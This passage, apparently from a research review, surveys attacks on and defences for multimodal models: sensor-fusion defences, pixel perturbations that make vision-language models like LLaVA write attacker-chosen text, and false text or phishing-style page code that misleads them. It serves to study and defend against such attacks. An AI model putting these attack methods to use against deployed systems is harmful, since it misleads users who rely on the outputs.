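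None of these tests involves an attacker. Yang and colleagues, who tested fusion on EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI, later adapted the new layer to their own models and trained it on single-modality attacks. Under attack, the adapted models reached only 6.6% to 12.0% accuracy on action recognition and an average precision of 4 to 9 on car detection. However, the adapted car detector scored 71.4 on clean data, against 93.5 for the undefended one. It seems to have trained badly, so this is weak evidence against the original method.

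### Finding the odd one out

The defence that Yang and colleagues propose tries to identify the perturbed modality and leave it out. It adds two parts to a finished model with $k$ modalities. The odd-one-out network compares the features from all the modalities and outputs $k+1$ probabilities: one for each modality being the perturbed one, and one for all of them being clean. The fusion layer then has $k+1$ branches. Each of the first $k$ combines every modality except one, and the last combines them all. Writing $z$ for the features, $e_i$ for the branches and $o_i$ for the probabilities, the combined features are

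$$z_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{k+1}o_i(z)\,e_i(z).$$

In the earlier example with three votes, the attacked modality had a margin of −12 and the other two had +3 each. If each branch simply averaged its inputs, the branch without the attacked modality would give +3, the other two partial branches −4.5 each, and the full branch −2. With a probability of 70% on the branch that excludes the attacked modality and 10% on each of the others, the result is +1 and the answer is correct. With equal probabilities, the result is −2. If the other branches share the remainder equally, the correct branch needs a probability of more than 55%, and this threshold rises if the attack produces a larger margin. Because the probabilities weight the branches rather than select one, the perturbed modality always has some effect on the result.

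For each batch, the training program computes the losses on clean inputs, then attacks each modality in turn, using the whole defended model to find the perturbation. It updates the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers so that they identify the perturbed modality and still solve the task. The feature extractors keep their weights from ordinary training.

#### Results under adaptive attack

Yang and colleagues tested the defence with the same ten-step PGD attacks and word replacements that had broken the undefended models, but gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. For comparison, they trained a model with learned gates on the same kind of attacks. The oracle is a model trained without the attacked modality, which assumes that modality is known in advance. The last column shows how often the odd-one-out network identified the attacked modality; guessing would be right 25% of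 the time.

| Task | Attacked modality | Gates | Odd-one-out | Oracle | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Video frames | 6.2% | 16.8% | 21.9% | 73.4% |
| Action | Optical flow | 14.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% | 88.6% |
| Action | Sound | 7.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% | 84.7% |
| Cars | Camera image | 57.2 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5% |
| Cars | LiDAR depth | 46.5 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 98.2% |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 41.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.0% |
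| Opinion, two classes | Sound | 69.31% | 73.18% | 78.64% | 95.3% |
| Opinion, two classes | Video | 64.23% | 69.94% | 73.36% | 91.2% |
| Opinion, two classes | Text | 59.39% | 66.13% | 69.82% | 86.4% |

Without a defence, action accuracy was 0.0% under all of these attacks, and average precision for cars was at most 14.3. The defence recovers between 77% and 93% of the oracle's action accuracy and at least 94% of its average precision for cars. (The paper's supplement gives 21.1% instead of 22.1% for the optical flow attack.) The defence does worst on actions when the attacker perturbs the video frames, which is also when the odd-one-out network makes the most mistakes.

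The oracle is not a strict upper limit, although Yang and colleagues label it as one, because a slightly damaged modality can still be worth using. Under weaker attacks, built against a single-modality classifier, the defended model beats the oracle on actions, scoring 24.5% compared with 21.9% when the frames are perturbed.

Performance on clean data changes little. Action accuracy rises from 30.2% to 31.4%, two-class opinion accuracy rises from 79.82% to 82.03%, and average precision for cars falls from 93.5 to 90.6. The action result is surprising because the odd-one-out network wrongly flags a third of the clean clips. Leaving out one clean modality lowers accuracy by only a few points, and the additional training of the fusion layers may make up for that loss.

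Yang and colleagues also replaced the odd-one-out network with a random one. Under attack, accuracy on action recognition fell to 0.0% and average precision for cars fell to at most 17.9, so the defence depends on identifying the perturbed modality in these tasks. On the opinion task, the random version still reached 74.48% accuracy when the sound was attacked, slightly more than the original, and 62.98% when the text was attacked. Most of the gain on this task seems to come from training the fusion layers on attacked inputs, though the random version was less accurate than the original on clean data, at 75.41%.

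Ten steps of PGD are a fairly mild test of such a defence. When the odd-one-out network is very confident, its probabilities hardly respond to small changes, so the gradient is of little use in misleading it. A stronger attack would first push the network towards flagging a clean modality and then raise the task loss. Yang and colleagues' other tests, which use transferred, targeted and feature-level attacks, do not aim at the odd-one-out network in this way.

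### Why two modalities are not enough

Suppose a camera indicates a clear road and a LiDAR indicates an obstacle. The road may be blocked and the camera under attack, or the road may be clear and the LiDAR under attack. If the attacker can make perturbed features look like ordinary ones, both situations produce the same features, and no fusion rule can be right in both. A third sensor can resolve the disagreement. By the same reasoning, withstanding attacks on $t$ modalities at once requires at least $2t+1$ modalities.

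The number of branches also grows. With five modalities and up to two under attack, the fusion layer would need 16 branches, one for each set of modalities it might leave out. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several modalities to future work.

The third modality helps only if its information overlaps with that of the other two. The sound of chopping is compatible with an onion or a carrot, so it doesn't show whether the frames or the optical flow are wrong about the vegetable. The three KITTI inputs all describe where objects are, and the odd-one-out network is right at least 93% of the time. The EPIC-Kitchens inputs complement each other more, so they are often inconsistent even without an attack.

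Comparing the predictions of separate single-modality models worked less well than comparing features. On EPIC-Kitchens, it identified the attacked modality only 41% to 55% of the time. Yang and colleagues suggest that the features contain useful context that the predictions lack.

The modalities must also be hard to attack together. If someone altered the scene in front of the KITTI cameras, both the image and the stereo depth map could be wrong, and the LiDAR would then appear to be the perturbed modality.

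### Penalising the most sensitive modality

Yang and colleagues leave the feature extractors unchanged, so each modality stays as fragile as before. VARMAT, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, is instead designed to make the model less sensitive to changes in any modality's features. It builds on their measure of a modality's vulnerability, which is the size of its features multiplied by the size of the loss gradient.

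Zhang and colleagues first use this measure to design a stronger attack, which divides one budget among the modalities in each input. In the earlier example, using the whole budget on the picture raised the loss by 0.2, and using it on the sound raised it by 0.4. Dividing it evenly would raise the loss by 0.3. To first order, the strongest attack is therefore a single-modality attack that uses the whole budget on the most vulnerable modality. They instead give more of the budget to vulnerable modalities but leave some for the rest.

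For training, they add a penalty to the loss on attacked features:

$$\beta\sum_m\|\nabla_{z_m}L\|,$$

where $z_m$ are the features of modality $m$. The penalty leaves out the size of the features because a network could otherwise lower it by shrinking them towards zero. When Zhang and colleagues tried the full product, accuracy under feature attacks looked excellent, at 73% to 76%, but dropped to between 3% and 30% when they attacked the inputs instead.

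Leaving feature size out of the penalty creates the opposite loophole. Doubling a modality's features and halving the weights that follow them halves its penalty, but an attack with a budget proportional to feature size does the same damage as before. Normalisation inside the network may limit this.

#### Gains by dataset and attack

Zhang and colleagues added the penalty to four fast training methods based on one-step attacks. They tested it on CMU-MOSEI, UR-FUNNY (recognising humour from video, text and sound) and AVMNIST (which combines images and sound). The table gives accuracy without and with the penalty under their strongest attack, a ten-step PGD that splits the budget according to vulnerability, with the total budget parameter λ set to 0.5.

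| Base method | CMU-MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | AVMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 55.12% → 64.91% | 38.19% → 53.97% | 0.33% → 0.80% |
| FGSM-EP | 58.86% → 65.00% | 47.73% → 54.54% | 0.06% → 8.53% |
| FGSM-MEP | 58.65% → 64.20% | 44.52% → 52.36% | 0.22% → 2.63% |
| FGSM-PCO | 53.63% → 58.15% | 35.82% → 58.03% | 0.37% → 0.84% |

The average gains are 6.5, 13.2 and 3.0 points. Under ordinary PGD they are 6.3, 12.5 and 5.0. The abstract's figures of 12.73, 22.21 and 11.19 are the largest gains for any combination of base method and attack. On AVMNIST, even the best model is wrong more than 90% of the time under the strongest attack, and the penalty lowers that model's clean accuracy by 5.6 points.

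The comparison also favours the penalty because all the networks were trained on attacks with λ = 0.01, fifty times weaker than those in this test. With λ = 0.2, the gains on CMU-MOSEI under PGD shrink to between 1.1 and 3.6 points. Training the base methods on stronger attacks would show whether the penalty provides any benefit that ordinary adversarial training cannot.

The attacks on the inputs raise a more serious doubt: robustness to changes in features may not carry over to changes in the inputs, which are what an attacker can usually reach. With λ = 0.1, the four networks with the penalty kept 9.58%, 50.03%, 39.33% and 53.67% accuracy on CMU-MOSEI under these attacks. FGSM-RS had the lowest accuracy, although it had the largest gain under ordinary PGD on the features. The test does not show that the penalty is useless, because the input changes can go beyond realistic values and there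 are no matching figures for the base methods.

#### Training on one modality's attacks

Zhang and colleagues also report that VARMAT makes CMU-MOSEI models more robust to attacks on the most vulnerable modality alone, without reducing robustness to attacks on the others. Training only on attacks against that modality does not work as well. For three of the four base methods, models trained with attacks on only the video were less accurate under a PGD attack on all modalities than models trained with ordinary multimodal attacks. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, reports that adversarial training on one input channel can reduce robustness to attacks on the others.

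Training directly on the attack that allocates the budget according to vulnerability did even worse, lowering accuracy under PGD by 12 to 46 points compared with the base methods. According to Zhang and colleagues, changing budgets interfere with methods that reuse perturbations from earlier epochs. That cannot be the whole explanation, because FGSM-RS lost 20 points without reusing perturbations.

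### A certificate from random samples

All the results so far depend on the attacks the researchers tried. *MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) offers a guarantee against a different kind of attacker, who may change a few elements of each modality in any way. An element can be a pixel, a video frame or a single value in a sound recording.

The defence classifies many random samples of the input and takes a vote:

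1. From the $n_i$ elements of each modality, draw $k_i$ at random and discard the rest.
2. Classify what remains with an ordinary multimodal model, trained on similarly reduced inputs.
3. Repeat this 100 times and choose the most common answer.

If the attacker changes $r_i$ elements of each modality, the probability that a sample contains none of them is

$$q=\prod_i\binom{n_i-r_i}{k_i}\Big/\binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

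The attack cannot affect those samples. At most, it can move a share $1-q$ of the votes from the leading class to the runner-up. The attack therefore cannot change the answer if the leading class leads by at least $2(1-q)$, apart from a tiny rounding correction.

Wang and colleagues tested this on RAVDESS, a set of recordings in which actors express seven emotions. Each clip has 108 video frames and 79,380 sound values, and the defence draws 5 of the frames and 1,000 of the sound values. If the attacker changes eight of each, $q$ is about 0.68 × 0.90, or 0.61, so the leading class has to be ahead by 78 percentage points. The defence guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the test clips. Randomized ablation, an earlier method that draws from all the elements in one pool, could not guarantee a correct answer for any of them.

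The number of samples explains part of this contrast. Even if all 100 votes agree, they show only that the true share is above about 91.5%, at the confidence level Wang and colleagues use. Randomized ablation needs a lead of 92 points here, so it could not have certified any clip. MMCert has the same problem when the attacker changes ten elements of each modality, because it then needs a lead of 93 points, and its certified accuracy is also zero. A thousand samples would remove this limit for both methods but take ten times the computation.

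#### What the guarantee leaves out

More samples can help only so much, because no lead can exceed 100 points. With these settings, the guarantee covers at most 11 changed elements in each modality. The limit is 13 frames, less than half a second, if the attacker changes only the video, and 54 values, or about 2.4 milliseconds, if only the sound is changed. A faint perturbation of the whole recording, like those in the PGD tests, is far outside the guarantee.

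MMCert also gains little from having a clean modality, because each vote uses samples from every modality. If an attacker replaces the whole video, every sample contains altered frames, and the guarantee no longer holds even though the sound is intact. Yang and colleagues' defence, by contrast, can ignore a perturbed modality entirely.

Wang and colleagues also certified the labelling of road pixels on KITTI, using a colour image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. When they drew 9,000 colour pixels and 1,000 depth pixels, the guarantee covered at most 35 changed pixels if only the colour image was perturbed, which is less than a six-by-six patch, and at most 322 if only the depth image was. They therefore recommend drawing fewer elements from the modality that the attacker can change more, as long as accuracy on clean inputs does not suffer.

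### Comparing the defences

The four defences assume such different attackers that their scores cannot rank them.

| Defence | Attacker assumed | Main cost | Clean performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Ghosh | Random noise in any one source | An extra forward pass per source on noisy batches | Cars: 72.7 → 67.1 |
| Yang and colleagues | Small changes throughout any one of at least three modalities | A multi-step attack on every modality during training | Cars: 93.5 → 90.6; actions: 30.2% → 31.4% |
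| Zhang and colleagues | Changes to the features of all modalities | A gradient penalty during training | CMU-MOSEI: 77.9% → 78.1% to 79.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any change to a few elements of each modality | 100 predictions per input | Above 60% on RAVDESS |

Yang and colleagues present fixed feature extractors as a way to save computation. On KITTI, they train only 6.8 million of 208 million parameters, but on EPIC-Kitchens the trained fusion network has 57.9 million parameters and the fixed extractors have 30.8 million. The attacks also have to pass through the extractors. With three modalities and ten attack steps per modality, each training example needs 30 gradient computations before the update. Zhang and colleagues use one-step attacks, which need much less computation, and report that the penalty adds a small, constant amount of time.

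For a system with three overlapping sensors, the odd-one-out defence is the best-supported defence against a single perturbed modality, because it was tested with adaptive attacks on the actual inputs and its gains are very large. With two sensors, it has no majority to rely on, so making each modality less fragile is more promising. The defences could also work together, since a more robust feature extractor would leave less damage for the fusion layer to detect.

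### A price for each modality

None of these methods uses a distributional attacker. Zhang and colleagues' attack comes closest, but it divides a separate budget within each input, so it cannot perturb one input less in order to perturb another more. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a multimodal model against a distributional attacker with a separate cost for each modality.

The penalised training of Sinha and colleagues would extend to this case easily. With a price $\gamma_m$ for modality $m$, the attacker's best net gain on an input is

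$$\max_{x'}\Big\{J(x',y)-\sum_m\gamma_m\|x'_m-x_m\|^2\Big\}.$$

Suppose the loss rises with a slope of 2 for the camera input and 6 for the LiDAR input. With a penalty weight of 1 on both, the attacker changes the camera input by 1 and the LiDAR input by 3. Raising the LiDAR's weight to 3 reduces its change to 1. Separate weights could therefore account for different units or for a sensor that is harder to reach, and an infinite weight would rule out changes to that sensor.

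An infinite cost for changing two or more modalities could model an attacker who changes only one modality of each input. The net gain would then be the largest of the single-modality gains, similar to Kim and Ghosh's loss, except that the attacker would choose the modality separately for each input. This can raise the average loss considerably. For example, if attacking the camera gives losses of 3 and 1 on two inputs, and attacking the LiDAR gives 1 and 3, then attacking the same modality on both inputs gives an average loss of 2, while attacking whichever modality gives the higher loss on each input gives an average of 3.

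## Image perturbation and reliance on text in vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and some text, such as a question, and writes a reply. Like a system with one camera and one LiDAR, it has no third input to help resolve a conflict between the two, but images and text differ far more than camera and LiDAR data do. An attacker can slightly adjust hundreds of thousands of pixel values without anyone noticing, whereas a changed word is easy to notice. But the network that writes the reply was trained mostly on text, so false text may mislead it more easily than a false image.

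### How the image reaches the language model

Most vision-language models join an image encoder and a language model that developers first train separately. The encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small connecting network converts these into the same form as the vectors that represent words. The language model processes the image and word vectors together and writes the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, divides an image of 448 by 448 pixels into 1,024 patches and passes 256 vectors to its language model.

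Much of the research uses LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two open models from 2023. Both use the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP also has a text encoder, and training brings each image's features close to those of its caption. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. It compares the image's features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity, a measure of how close two vectors are in direction.

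The language model receives features from an image encoder rather than the pixels themselves. If a perturbation shifts the features of a street towards those of a beach, the language model may fluently describe a beach. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* that encoders share the weaknesses of ordinary image classifiers and pass misleading features on to the rest of the model. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) measured the shift in LLaVA in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They found an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 between the features of clean and attacked images, where 1 would mean the same direction.

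### Captions and answers under attack

Researchers usually score captions with CIDEr, which compares them with captions written by people and gives more weight to distinctive phrases. Good models can score above 100. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5 by changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. Its CIDEr score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, fell from 115.5 to 4.0. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, fell from 74.5% to 2.9%, and to 0.0% when changes of up to 4/255 were allowed. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing without the picture would have scored much higher.

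The same perturbations also work across models. LLaVA's captioning score was 25.5 on images that Schlarmann and colleagues had perturbed to mislead OpenFlamingo. OpenFlamingo's score fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on images perturbed to mislead LLaVA. The attack probably transfers because the two models share an encoder, although their language models and connecting networks differ. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) computes perturbations from the encoder alone and finds that current models are still vulnerable.

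An attacker can also choose what the model writes. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce each of six sentences, such as false financial advice, on 25 images. At a perturbation size of 2/255, all 150 attempts succeeded. The attack used 10,000 steps per image and was much less successful with 500.

Untargeted results also depend on the attack. Malik and colleagues ran 100 steps of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD with one correct answer as the label, which lowered LLaVA's VQAv2 accuracy only to 28.4% at 4/255 and 26.3% at 8/255. A stronger attack lowered it to zero at 8/255 by using several correct answers and attacking the surviving images again at higher numerical precision.

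Newer models also lose accuracy under attack. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that without a defence, Qwen3-VL-8B, which has a different encoder design, drops to 28.7% in captioning and 37.9% in question answering when attacked.

### Making the encoder robust

Since the perturbation enters through the encoder, an obvious defence is to fine-tune the encoder on attacked images and leave the language model alone. Mao and colleagues introduced the supervised form, TeCoA, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Write φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the phrase that names class $k$. For an image $x$ of class $y$, TeCoA minimises

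$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\;-\log\frac{e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(x'),\psi(t_k))}}.$$

This is ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, with cosine similarities as the class scores. It raised CLIP's robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the loss has two faults for a vision-language model. It only involves the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the features of anything else may become distorted. It also ignores the length of the feature vector. If fine-tuning doubled every feature, the loss would stay the same, but the language model would receive inputs twice as large as those it was trained on.

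Their unsupervised method, FARE, needs no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_0$, and minimises

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\delta}\|\phi(x')-\phi_0(x)\|^2.$$

The unchanged image is one of the permitted versions $x'$, so the loss also covers clean images. If the loss for an image is at most $r^2$, the new encoder's features for that image lie within $r$ of the original features, whether or not the image is attacked. Anyone can therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model.

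Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that the similarity to any phrase changes by at most $2/\|\phi_0(x)\|$ times the shift in the features. For features of length 10 and a shift of 0.5, the bound is 0.1, so the predicted class cannot change if the highest similarity exceeds the next highest by more than 0.2.

FARE needs about 0.2% of the computation used in CLIP's original training, which processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats. FARE makes two passes over ImageNet, or about 2.6 million images, and each image needs ten attack steps and an update.

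The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder. The number after each method is its training budget in units of 1/255.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 33.8% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 34.9% | 23.0% |
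| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 41.0% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 40.7% | 30.5% |

FARE writes better captions than TeCoA with and without an attack. On VQAv2 its advantage is almost entirely on clean images. The attacked scores come from 500 images, so differences of a point or so mean little.

None of the 150 targeted attacks at 4/255 succeeded against the encoders trained at that budget. But Malik and colleagues found that targeted attacks largely succeed against FARE, Schlarmann and colleagues' encoder, at 8/255. Schlarmann and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that stealthy attacks on users are "no longer possible" with it.

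Robust fine-tuning also makes a model worse at perceiving ordinary images. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image. LLaVA's F1 score on it, which penalizes both missed and imagined objects, fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

### Robust pre-training and later methods

Several later methods also fine-tune CLIP briefly. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) again uses text to guide the fine-tuning. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) combines TeCoA, which does better on ImageNet, with FARE, which does better elsewhere. Gains over the older methods can be modest. At 8/255, the method in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) beat FARE by an average of 1.8 CIDEr points in captioning and 1.4 points in question answering.

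Much larger gains have come from training the encoder on attacked images from the start. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder this way on web data. Against attacks at 4/255, it classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE, although its training used neither ImageNet's images nor its labels. The comparison somewhat favors the new encoder because it is a larger network. They then trained LLaVA itself on attacked images, and report that robustness improved over earlier work by about 30% in captioning and 20% in question answering.

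Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using a robustly pre-trained encoder the same size as CLIP's. They trained LLaVA's connecting network and language model to work with the new encoder's features, so those features did not have to stay close to CLIP's. The table gives averages over two captioning and four question-answering datasets at 8/255. "Strong" is the attack that repeatedly targets the surviving images.

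| Model | Captions, clean | PGD | Strong | Answers, clean | PGD | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Robust pre-training | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

FARE's captioning score under the strong attack is a third of its score under PGD, so the weaker attack made it look much more robust than it is. Robust pre-training more than triples the score under the strong attack and also improves results on clean images. In the last row, the language model and connecting network were also trained on attacked images during instruction tuning. This adds 4.3 points to question answering under the strong attack but only 1.9 to captioning. The resulting model scores 84.8 on POPE, close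 to ordinary LLaVA's 86.4 in the same tests.

Malik and colleagues blame FARE's limits on the requirement to stay close to CLIP, but dropping that requirement is not enough. An encoder trained robustly on ImageNet alone was free to use any features, yet it did worse than FARE under the strong attack, scoring 7.3 in captioning and 10.1% in question answering. Malik and colleagues also conclude that large-scale training on images alone is insufficient and that captions are critical. But the ImageNet encoder was smaller and was trained on far less data, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of captions from that of scale.

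Adversarial training of the language model fails if the encoder is fragile. When Malik and colleagues tried it with ordinary CLIP, average question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% on clean images and remained at zero under the strong attack. Wang and colleagues also report that such training ruined their model. The zero accuracy in Malik and colleagues' test means that the image still strongly influenced the model's answers, even though the training had made the model worse at using it. A model that ignored the image would have given the same answers with or without the attack.

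A defence that needs less computation adds random noise to the image before the encoder processes it. Malik and colleagues found that noise raised the similarity between clean and attacked features from 0.53 to 0.71 and raised ordinary LLaVA's scores under attack to those of robust models. The gain held against an attack that averaged over many noisy copies, but they say it does not extend to fully adaptive attackers. Warning the model in the prompt that the image might be perturbed hardly helped.

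### When the text is false

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, studied the opposite case, where the image is correct and the accompanying text is wrong. They used 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and websites. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote a true description that gave away the right answer and a false one that supported a wrong answer. A third version paired the question with an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The prompt warned the models that the text might contain errors.

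To measure reliance on text, they asked each question with only the image, with only the text and with both. They kept the cases in which the first two answers differed. The text preference ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{text}}}{p_{\text{text}}+p_{\text{image}}},$$

where $p_{\text{text}}$ and $p_{\text{image}}$ are the shares of combined answers that match the text-only and the image-only answer. If 60 of 100 answers follow the text, 20 follow the image and 20 match neither, the ratio is 75%.

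The table covers seven of the ten models. The first three columns are for photographs from VQAv2. In the last two, the model must identify a website's brand from a screenshot, and the false text is page code that names another brand, as on a phishing site.

| Model | Photographs, no added text | False text | Text preference | Websites, no added text | False code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
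| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 88.8% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3% | 49.3% | 59.4% | 87.4% | 41.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% | 78.6% | 55.3% |

False text lowers the accuracy of LLaVA-NeXT-7B by more than 50 points but does not lower that of Claude Sonnet. Deng and colleagues call the general pattern "blind faith in text", a description that fits the open models much better than the best commercial ones. The text preference ratio can also be misleading, since Qwen2-VL-7B has nearly the same ratio as GPT-4o but loses 35 points of accuracy instead of 8, presumably because many of its answers match neither the image nor the text.

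Larger language models follow false text somewhat less, and models follow it more when it comes before the image. They also tend to follow whichever source, the image or the text, leads to a more confident answer on its own. Deng and colleagues suggest that the bias toward text comes from training on far more text than image-text pairs.

Telling LLaVA-NeXT-7B to focus on the image raised its accuracy when the text was false from 28.7% to only 34.3%. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, some with true and some with false text, raised that accuracy to 71.3%. Fine-tuning also lowered accuracy when the text was true from 92.3% to 87.6%, because the model made less use of helpful text as well. The benefit carried over to documents and websites but hardly to mathematics.

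All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures describe an older generation. Researchers were still investigating the bias in September 2026 (*When Words Speak Louder than Images*), but its size in that year's leading models is unclear.

### Whether reliance on text blunts an image attack

Suppose a model adds the evidence from image and text, each measured as a margin in favour of the right answer. The image's margin is +4 when clean and −6 under attack, and the text's margin is +3 when true and −3 when false.

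| Weight of the text | Attacked image, true text | Clean image, false text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +1 |
| 3 | +3 | −5 |

With a text weight of 1, the image attack succeeds and the false text fails, while a weight of 3 reverses the results. Relying more on text therefore makes the model less vulnerable to image attacks but more vulnerable to false text, and it helps against an image attack only if the text contains evidence for the right answer.

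Even without a description, the patterns a language model has learned about likely sentences might override a perturbed image. Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupted but Correct*, looked for this effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They perturbed 200 photographs by up to 16/255 to make the model write "A coconut." The word "coconut" appeared in only 38 of the captions.

They then tracked how highly the model ranked "coconut" among its 152,064 tokens at each layer. In a sample of images on which the attack failed, the perturbation had raised the word by an average of 3,619 places when the features entered the language model. By the last layer, the word ranked 1,580 places lower than it did for the clean images. This fits the idea that the language model suppressed the false signal.

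Other parts of their account are weaker. They say the language model amplified the signal in the images for which the attack worked, but for those images the gain shrank from 5,724 places to 3,754. They also say the encoder does not distinguish the two groups, although its initial shift was over 50% larger in the group where the attack worked. Finally, they report that once the model had written "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th for all 200 images, clean or attacked. That would mean the picture had no influence on the next word, which is hard to believe of a model that describes pictures, so a measurement error seems more likely.

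The attack may also have been too weak. It ran for 500 steps in each of two stages, and Schlarmann and colleagues found that 500 steps were far too few to test LLaVA properly. A caption can also be wrong without mentioning a coconut. The evidence that language expectations protect a model is therefore thin, and it comes from one model and one target sentence.

Any such protection seems unreliable, judging by the LLaVA models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B usually followed false text, yet its close relative LLaVA-1.5 answered almost no questions correctly under a strong image attack. The prompt in that attack contained a question but no description that could have made up for the damaged image. Some of the accuracy that LLaVA-1.5 kept under plain PGD may have come from guessing from the question. Such guessing could also make a defence look better than it is. *PDA* (2026), which defends models by adding text,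 uses VQAv2 partly because its questions are harder to answer from the wording alone.

Deng and colleagues did not perturb any images, and the image attacks described here did not include false descriptions. It is unclear whether anyone has measured both weaknesses in the same models. A suitable test would evaluate each model on clean and attacked images, with true text, false text and no added text. It could also show whether fine-tuning a model to rely less on text makes image attacks more harmful, as the calculation above predicts.

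### Words inside the picture

Text inside an image can also mislead a model. In a typographic attack, someone adds words that contradict what the picture shows, such as a "pear" label on an apple. CLIP is a natural target because it is trained to match images with captions, and captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign. A picture of a word can therefore have features close to those of the thing the word names.

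A label of this kind is easy to see and far exceeds a budget of 8/255, but small perturbations can have a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues ran ordinary ℓ∞ attacks on their robust version of LLaVA, written words emerged in the perturbed images, although the attack was not designed to produce text. This is probably because robust training had made the model resistant to meaningless patterns, which left words among the most effective changes. Wang and colleagues give examples but do not measure how often words appear.

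Models often have to read words in images, so they cannot simply ignore them, but robust fine-tuning makes them worse at reading. In Malik and colleagues' tests, switching from CLIP to FARE lowered clean accuracy on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs, from 42.9% to 31.0%, while the robustly pre-trained encoder scored 39.0%. The relative loss with FARE was 28% on TextVQA, compared with 11% on VQAv2. An encoder that reads poorly might be harder to mislead with a label, in which case the better robust encoders would be more exposed to typographic attacks than FARE. Testing all three encoders on the same mislabelled objects would settle this.
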